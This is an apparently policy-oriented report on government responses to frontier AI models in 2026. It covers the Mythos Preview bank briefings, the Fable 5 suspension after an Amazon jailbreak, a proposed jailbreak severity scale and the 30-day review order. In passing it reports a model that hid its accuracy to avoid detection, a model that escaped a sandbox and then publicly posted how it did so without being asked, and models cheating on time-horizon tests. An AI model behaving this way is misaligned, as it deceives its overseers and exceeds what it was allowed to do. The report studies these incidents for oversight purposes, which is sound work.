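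The officials probably knew about the results before the public did. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* cites a source who said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports Anthropic's statement that the briefings included CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. The article's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not find out whether anyone had accepted. As far as outsiders can tell, Bessent and Powell acted on Anthropic's own account of its model.

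The administration also urged the banks to use Mythos to look for flaws in their systems, and Wall Street banks began testing it internally, according to Insider.gr's *ΒοΕ*. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Seven weeks later, American regulators still had not set formal expectations for banks on AI and cyber risk, as Pape (2026) noted in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*.

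Regulators abroad also started with meetings. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) held urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to a Financial Times report cited in CNA's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model*. Bug's *Uzbuna među europskim i svjetskim regulatorima zbog Anthropica* reports that South Korea's financial regulators called in security chiefs from banks and insurers, Australian regulators watched developments, and EU officials met Anthropic.

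Some of these regulators then gave written advice. On 29 April, Canada's banking regulator emailed technology, security and risk chiefs at banks and insurers. *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the regulator's warning that models like Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". The email came with a list of sound practices, but the government redacted parts before releasing it.

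CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that on 15 May the three British authorities issued a joint statement asking firms to find and fix vulnerabilities faster and to prepare for disruption. The FCA published the statement with a note that it was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Two weeks later the European Central Bank told the banks it supervises to speed up their fixes. Official interest continued after the initial alarm. In July the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board both published reports on AI risks to finance, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). In October, Constantin's *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that supervisors were asking banks about their recovery plans.

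Almost all of this was aimed at banks. Financial regulators have power over banks but not over AI developers, so they warned the banks.

### The test results or the decision to withhold the model

On 10 April, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that the precautions included "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release of the model" until officials had worked everything out. The public record suggests that the government did not bring about the restriction, which would otherwise be the strongest official response in this case. Anthropic's partners had already used the model for several weeks before the announcement. In the system card, Anthropic presents the restriction as its own decision, based on its tests, and says its scaling policy (the company's own rules on safeguards) did not require it. Anthropic may also have made a promise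 to officials, but there is no public evidence that they asked for the restriction first.

The bank meeting is harder to explain. UK AISI published its results later, so they cannot have prompted it, though they may have influenced British and Canadian advice in the following weeks. Officials learned of Anthropic's results along with its decision to withhold the model, and the two probably reinforced each other. A company that holds back its best model gives up sales, which makes its claim of danger more believable than a test score alone would, although critics have long suspected AI companies of using such warnings as marketing.

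The best evidence that the results themselves mattered is the response to Opus 4.6. A month earlier, under the same administration, Anthropic had published results from the same kind of test, in which Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks, and no urgent meeting seems to have followed. Mythos Preview produced 181, and that result was part of a package that brought five chief executives to the Treasury. This isn't a clean comparison, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and withheld Mythos Preview. But it is hard to imagine Bessent and Powell calling the meeting if Anthropic had withheld a model that was no better at hacking than Opus 4.6.

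Other responses depended on Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from general release. The administration had to encourage banks to use Mythos partly because they could not buy it. Organizations outside the United States did not yet have full access, which gave foreign regulators a reason to talk to Anthropic directly. CMS reports that Anthropic agreed, at the request of the Bank of England's governor, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on weaknesses Mythos had found. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, officials would have had less to negotiate with the company but a more urgent need to warn banks, because attackers could have used it too.

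Access later widened without any public order from a government. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 2 June that it would add about 150 organizations, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then.

### Three risk ratings with no visible response

Officials seem to give much less weight to developers' risk ratings of their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which include stronger protection of the model's weights and limits on help with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" rating for biological risk in July 2025, and gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same rating for cyber risk in February 2026. Both companies acted as a precaution, before they had clear evidence that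 the models had reached the relevant thresholds.

| Disclosure | Evidence behind it | What others could do | Availability of the model | Public response by officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Developer could not rule out the risk | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | General release | None apparent |
| "High" in biology, July 2025 | Precaution | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | General release | None apparent |
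| "High" in cyber, February 2026 | Precaution | Fix software faster | General release | None apparent |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Thousands of real software flaws | Fix software faster | Selected partners | Meetings and written advice |

Officials may have responded privately to the three ratings, since the April meeting was also private and the public learned of it from the press.

One possible explanation is that officials act when there is a defensive step to take. This works fairly well for biology, where protection is slow and spread over many institutions, though a government could have pressed sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers more carefully. It does not work for GPT-5.3-Codex, because banks could have sped up their software fixes in February just as well as in April.

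Concrete evidence better explains why officials acted. Security staff can check and repair a 27-year-old flaw in a named operating system, and any technically competent official can understand why it matters. A "High" rating mostly describes which safeguards the developer will apply, so it gives outsiders little reason to respond themselves.

Concrete results make the danger more believable and a warning more useful. In the first section's example, the harm was 100 and delay made sense only above a 10% probability of danger. Suppose that a warning to banks has a downside of 0.1 and would avert a fifth of the harm, or 20. It is then worth giving once the probability passes 0.1 / 20, or 0.5%. Evidence that raises an official's estimate from 0.2% to 2% would justify a warning but fall far short of justifying a delay. If the warning is so vague that it would avert only a thousandth of the harm,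 though, the break-even probability is 100% and the official should not give it.

Mythos Preview was a bigger jump than the earlier models, Anthropic briefed officials in person, and it withheld the model. Any of these differences might also have been necessary for officials to act, and four cases are too few to rule that out.

### Why test results are hard to read

The April results were unusually easy to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. If a law required an official review above 40 hours, whether the model needed one would depend on that scoring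 choice, which few officials would know to ask about.

A finding of little or no effect can be just as misleading. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory biology tasks, some of them with AI help. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, against 6.6% of those without, or about four people against five if the groups were similar in size. A trial this small would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate, but a developer could still present the result as evidence that AI doesn't help novices. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, so the result was already out of date when it was published.

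Tests also stop being informative when models get too good at them. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic no longer considers that test informative for the best models. UK AISI expects simulations without defenders to stop being informative too. Anthropic also tried to measure whether its models were improving faster than before by combining many tests into a single index. It estimated a speed-up of 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the recent period.

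Three successes in 10 attempts is a small sample, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, though the improvement could be partly luck. The newer version also completed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. An official relying on the April report would by then have underestimated the model, even though its name had not changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also matched the original 3 in 10. The same problems affect AISI's estimates of how fast these capabilities are growing. AISI had warned that Mythos Preview was still improving with more computing at the limit it had set, so even the original result was a minimum.

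Models can also recognize when they are being tested. In the system card, Anthropic measures this awareness when the model does not express it and checks for deliberate underperformance. In one incident, an earlier version got the answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate, to avoid detection. A low score from a model that does this could be falsely reassuring.

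But a model cannot fake a working attack, and a flaw in OpenBSD is real whether or not the model detected the test. High capability scores are therefore much better evidence than low scores or reports of good behavior.

Behavior can also depend on conditions that tests don't reproduce. Anthropic reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before staff began using it widely in February 2026. A few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all involving early versions. In one, the model escaped a sandbox, as a tester had asked, and then posted details of how it had done so on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed these versions, partly because its automated tests did not imitate long sessions on computers with network access well.

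### A procedure for the next meeting

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, wrote the article on the April meeting for Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. He argues that an informal warning still has legal consequences. If one of the banks later suffers a serious attack, shareholders could claim that its directors ignored a red flag, and investors could ask why the bank's public filings didn't mention the risk. The Federal Trade Commission could argue that the bank's security was unreasonable given what its chief executive had heard. Without a record, neither side could show what the officials told the banks.

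Notice & Comment therefore proposes joint guidance from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators, working with CISA. It would have four parts:

1. Conditions for calling a meeting: a credible technical assessment that a model is materially better than earlier technology at finding or exploiting flaws, evidence that it has done so on software that supervised institutions use, and a finding that normal supervisory channels are inadequate.
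2. Required attendance by the chief executives of systemically important banks and other such financial institutions, and of major energy and healthcare organizations.
3. A confidential written summary, which the agencies would send to participants within a fixed time.
4. A duty on participants to pass the summary to their board's risk committee, document their analysis and include the findings in their regular cyber risk assessments.

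Shah expects agencies to object that written records can end up in court and limit what the agencies can do later. He answers that the banks' lawyers are already reconstructing the meeting and deciding what it required, and that the agencies can't correct them. That seems right, although a regulator who expects litigation over every summary might call fewer meetings, and an unrecorded warning is better than none.

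The conditions would make it easier for institutions to prepare and for officials to justify acting quickly. They would fall far short of a predefined response, because they would not oblige officials to hold a meeting. The United States had no such conditions in April, and the June 2026 executive order dealt with reviewing models before release.

The main gap in Shah's proposal is the word "credible", because he does not specify who should assess the model. He complains that outsiders cannot verify the basis for the April warning, but if Anthropic's own briefing counts as credible, a written summary would only preserve an unverified claim. CAISI could check the main results before the meeting, or soon afterwards if time is short. Officials can reasonably give a warning before the check is complete, since a warning imposes little burden, but they would need better evidence before imposing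 costly duties on banks or asking a developer to delay a release.

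## Claude Fable 5: an outside report and an 18-day suspension

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to it without a license, and Anthropic shut the model off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the restriction the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

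According to Anthropic, the trigger for the suspension was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had tested those safeguards with the government beforehand, and the tests had not led officials to stop the release.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5 at the same time, but only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look useful for hacking.

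Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped it attack these safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials about the planned release several times and they did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

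According to Herrera and Nolan's (2026) reconstruction in *The week that changed AI*, the finding reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models. Amazon had already informed Anthropic. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, but the content of those calls is not public.

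An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. An administration official said that colleagues had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

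Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg's sources familiar with the talks, that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

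### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send under the export control rules to privately notify a single company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to get an individual license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties.

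Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco as well as to a user in Toronto, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off all users.

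The legal basis was weak. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, mainly questions whether using a model over the internet exports anything, since users receive answers but never the model's weights. The Bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might train its own model on large numbers of Fable 5's answers. But the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though people can reverse engineer it with enough effort.

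The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One covers military intelligence users in a fixed set of countries, including China and Russia, while his letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology, and an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Anthropic nevertheless complied within hours, which shows that an order can take a model off the market the same day even if a court might later reject its legal basis.

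### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. In the days after Fable 5's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

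Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list was longer and included giving government testers early access to new models and their safeguards.

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are also undisclosed, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had broken them.

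### Two accounts of the finding

Anthropic says that the bypass exposed no capability unique to Fable 5. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

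Anthropic's 12 June statement mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities, not the exploit code. On 30 June, it described the episode as routine defensive work. However, the categories it published after the model's return list exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The exploit may well have been trivial, but the safeguards still let through a kind of output they were supposed to stop.

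Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Her assessment is the best outside support for Anthropic's view, although she did not claim to have run the comparison with other models.

Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a very different account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If that is true, the weaker models could not have matched those abilities. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the Amazon report or the other companies' findings.

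The government has said little on the record about the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he said this was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. The date and results of any such evaluation have not been made public.

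Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted, though strong safeguards could still have been too weak for this model. Some later commentary goes further. For instance, Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic never claimed that it did.

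Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to the bypass. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, and CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) likewise says the order followed Anthropic's failure to fix the problem and disable the model immediately. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

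Trust between Anthropic and the administration was already low. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic and the administration had agreed on a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos, but Anthropic then added about 50 more, one of which officials suspected of ties to China.

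That dispute explains parts of the order that the jailbreak does not. Lutnick wrote of a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. He also restricted Mythos 5, whose users didn't need a jailbreak because their version already had fewer safeguards. The Amazon report probably determined when the government acted, but the older suspicions may have made the order broader.

### A decision made in about a day

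The Amazon report did well on timing, one of the five tests from the first section. Officials acted about a day after Jassy's call, and they could still recall the model because it ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same report would have come too late for a recall.

Officials did much worse on interpretation. They had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and nobody had announced a standard for recalling a model. One emerged afterwards, when an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. No one quantified the bar, so a developer could not know in advance whether its model was over it.

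A standard of this kind partly answers the point about weaker models. A flaw in the safeguards of a very capable model is more worrying than the same flaw in a weak one, because someone may later find a bigger flaw. But a narrow jailbreak is poor evidence that a bigger one exists. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If so, testers will find them in good and bad safeguards alike.

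In the first section's example, suppose testers find a narrow jailbreak in 95% of dangerous releases and 90% of safe ones. Finding one would then raise the probability that a release is dangerous from 5% to 5.3%, below the 10% at which delay made sense. A universal jailbreak, which unblocks a wide range of harmful behavior, would be much more informative. If testers found one in 30% of dangerous releases and 1% of safe ones, the probability would rise to 61%. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June.

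Anthropic made the comparison with other models on the Friday itself, but officials lifted the controls only after the company had blocked the technique and made its commitments. More information about other models would probably have made little difference to these officials, either because they did not believe Anthropic or because their real concern was a lack of trust. That information would have mattered a great deal to an official who had to apply a published standard based on what a jailbreak adds to existing tools.

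Critics objected to the lack of a standard as much as to the decision. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", though it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Four House members, two from each party, sent him a letter with twelve questions on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had evaluated them by the same standard, and what would lead it to restore access. Kessler's testimony in July left most of these questions unanswered, but he confirmed that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order.

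Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to Steptoe. Officials in June could not know whether the bypass was as minor as Anthropic claimed, and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling it minor. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had little obvious reason to exaggerate. A shutdown can also be reversed, but the damage from a successful attack on a bank might be permanent.

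The strength of this argument depends on the length of the pause. Suppose that the delay cost of 10 in the example covers six months, so the delay cost of 18 days offline is about 1. The government can run the good test, which catches 80% of dangerous models, with the model online or offline. Taking the model offline first helps only if the model is dangerous and the test would catch it, and then it prevents only the harm the model would do during testing. With a 5% chance of danger, the chance that both conditions hold is 4%, so an 18-day pause is worthwhile if more than 25 of the 100 units of harm would have come in those 18 days (1 / 0.04). A three-day pause has a delay cost of about 0.17, so it is worthwhile if more than about 4 units would have come in those three days. Acting first was therefore much easier to justify on 12 June than keeping Fable 5 offline until 30 June, by which time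 officials had been able to examine the evidence for more than two weeks.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic responded by proposing a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and breadth is how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill are needed to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

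The developer adds up the scores to get a provisional level. It can raise this level, for example if no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

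The published facts allow a rough rating of the Amazon finding.

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On Fox Business' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, since weaker models did the same | High |
| Breadth | Low | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Perhaps moderate | Perhaps moderate |
| Discoverability | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Likely rating | CJS-0 | Upper half of the scale |

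The score for ease of weaponization is a guess. Anthropic called the bypass relatively simple, but nobody has published how much work an attack would have taken. Amazon reported the technique privately, which lowers discoverability, but its researchers seem to have found it within days of the release, so others might have too. By Anthropic's account, scoring stops at capability gain, so neither of these axes affects the result.

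The two accounts therefore lead to opposite ratings, almost entirely because of a fact that someone could check by giving the same tasks to other models. The scale's main advantage is that it would have helped officials focus on this comparison in June, when it mattered most. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and a CJS-0 rating from Anthropic would hardly have reassured officials who already distrusted the company. CAISI would be a better scorer, since it has tested the safeguards and has no product to sell.

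Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a security practitioner, makes a similar point about ownership and would prefer an independent owner such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards. It also warns against relying on a single score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the model for Anthropic's scale, rates software flaws without considering whether anyone is exploiting them or how exposed the affected system is, and CISA no longer bases federal deadlines for fixing flaws on it. Scoring jailbreaks this way has the same problem, because a bypass matters much more in a model that can operate a company's systems than in one that answers customers' questions.

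Anthropic has promised to begin fixing the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them. The draft does not specify a government response for any level, so officials who agreed that a finding was CJS-3 would still have to decide whether to recall the model.

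## The US 30-day review window and OpenAI's 2026 releases

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 off the market, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to show officials new models before their release. It provided for a voluntary review window of up to 30 days. The review works only if developers disclose their release plans.

OpenAI launched two flagship models in the next three months. Officials asked it to hold back the first, GPT-5.6, although OpenAI rated the model below its highest level of cyber risk. The second, GPT-6 Astra, reached that level, and OpenAI mentioned no request from officials in its announcements before the launch.

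### What the order provides for

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to do two things. The first was to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's Director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework that gives developers three options:

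1. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. They can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to secure critical infrastructure.

The review window comes before the release to partners, and the public release may be later. The window can last at most 30 days but has no minimum, so a developer that gave officials three days would comply with the order.

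The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help novices make biological weapons but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their model is covered, because the criteria are classified and the public has no chance to comment on them. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks secret but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers can tell whether to expect a review. Heim and Koessler proposed a similar role for training compute.

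Section 3 also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and the courts would have stopped it. The order therefore gives officials time but no new power over a release, and it does not specify what they should do about a model that scores far above the threshold.

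### Why 90 days became 30

The lobbying firm BGR writes that Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the industry because the rest of the order was practically the same. BGR does not explain how the White House settled on 30.

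The first section's example gives a rough idea of the loss from a longer window. Suppose again that a six-month delay causes a loss of 10, and that the government holds every model for the whole window while it runs the good test. The test is worth 2.65 to a government that puts the probability of danger at 5%, and 6.3 to one that puts it at 10%.

| Length of the wait | Cost of waiting | Net gain at 5% danger | Net gain at 10% danger |
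|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.78 | 1.87 | 5.52 |
| 30 days | 1.67 | 0.98 | 4.63 |
| 90 days | 5.00 | −2.35 | 1.30 |

If the probability of danger is 5%, the loss from a 90-day wait exceeds the value of even perfect information (4.5). At 10%, the wait is still worthwhile, so people who disagree about the length of the window may really disagree about the danger. The table is based on two assumptions. The first, that the test is equally good however long it takes, favours short windows. The second is that the model would otherwise go on sale on the first day of the wait. If the developer needs those weeks for its own testing, the loss from the review is much smaller.

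Companies care about the delay because leads are short. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, a model has typically held the lead for roughly seven weeks. Thirty days is about 60% of that time, and 90 days is nearly twice that time. But if every leading developer waits 30 days, all releases move back together and each lead lasts as long as before. A developer loses part of its lead only when a rival skips the review, which is voluntary, or is not subject to it, as is presumably true of Chinese developers.

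With a new leading model every seven weeks and a 30-day review of each, officials would be reviewing a leading model about 60% of the time. With 90-day reviews, they would be reviewing nearly two at once on average, not counting models that never took the lead.

### A framework that only participants can read

The government was testing models before Trump signed the order. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release, including in classified environments. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards so testers can see what a model can do if someone bypasses its protections. CAISI listed the benefits as information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clearer government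 understanding of AI. It mentioned no case in which a result had delayed a release.

Not every large developer had joined by then. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported on 24 June that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models too. It was also unclear which agency would lead. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models. The deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

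The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and the White House briefed companies on it three days later. Semafor reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, and that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said only participating companies would get the details. The order does not require the framework to be published.

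Stan (2026) reported on 9 September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. A day later it was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By early November, the administration had declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 3 December, officials met six AI companies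 about a separate accord on internal controls and outside audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do badly on it. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on access or on what happens after a bad result. If those rules were public, developers could prepare for them, and outsiders could tell whether officials applied them equally to companies they liked and disliked.

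Stan also reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, though Nvidia, which supports open models, had staff at the August meetings, and Axios' sources said open-source models came up. Review before release matters most for open models because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

### GPT-5.6: a request two weeks after the Fable 5 order

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, before the framework existed. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before that day, but it did not specify how long before, or whether officials had themselves tested the models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company had planned an open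 launch but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request.

Only a small group of trusted partners got access at first. Bloomberg counted 20 of them on Amazon's cloud service, according to The Stack. The government's role in choosing them is less clear. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that customers needed government clearance, but OpenAI described a process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. In its own announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

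Officials were looking at Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in Chromium and Firefox, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the top level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. On ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws into attacks, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. That puts it roughly at the informal bar that emerged from the Fable 5 episode.

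The restriction was broader than that bar would suggest. OpenAI also held back Terra, which it described as about as good as GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, and Luna, the cheapest of the three. Both had improved at hacking when given more time to reason, which may have justified some caution. Officials may also have asked for a limited launch without distinguishing between the models, or OpenAI may have found it simpler to hold back all three.

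Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models, and the company released them the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Roytburg and Nolan had reported that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards, so OpenAI may have needed part of the wait for testing anyway. But the public accounts do not mention any test result or new safeguard that persuaded officials to approve the release.

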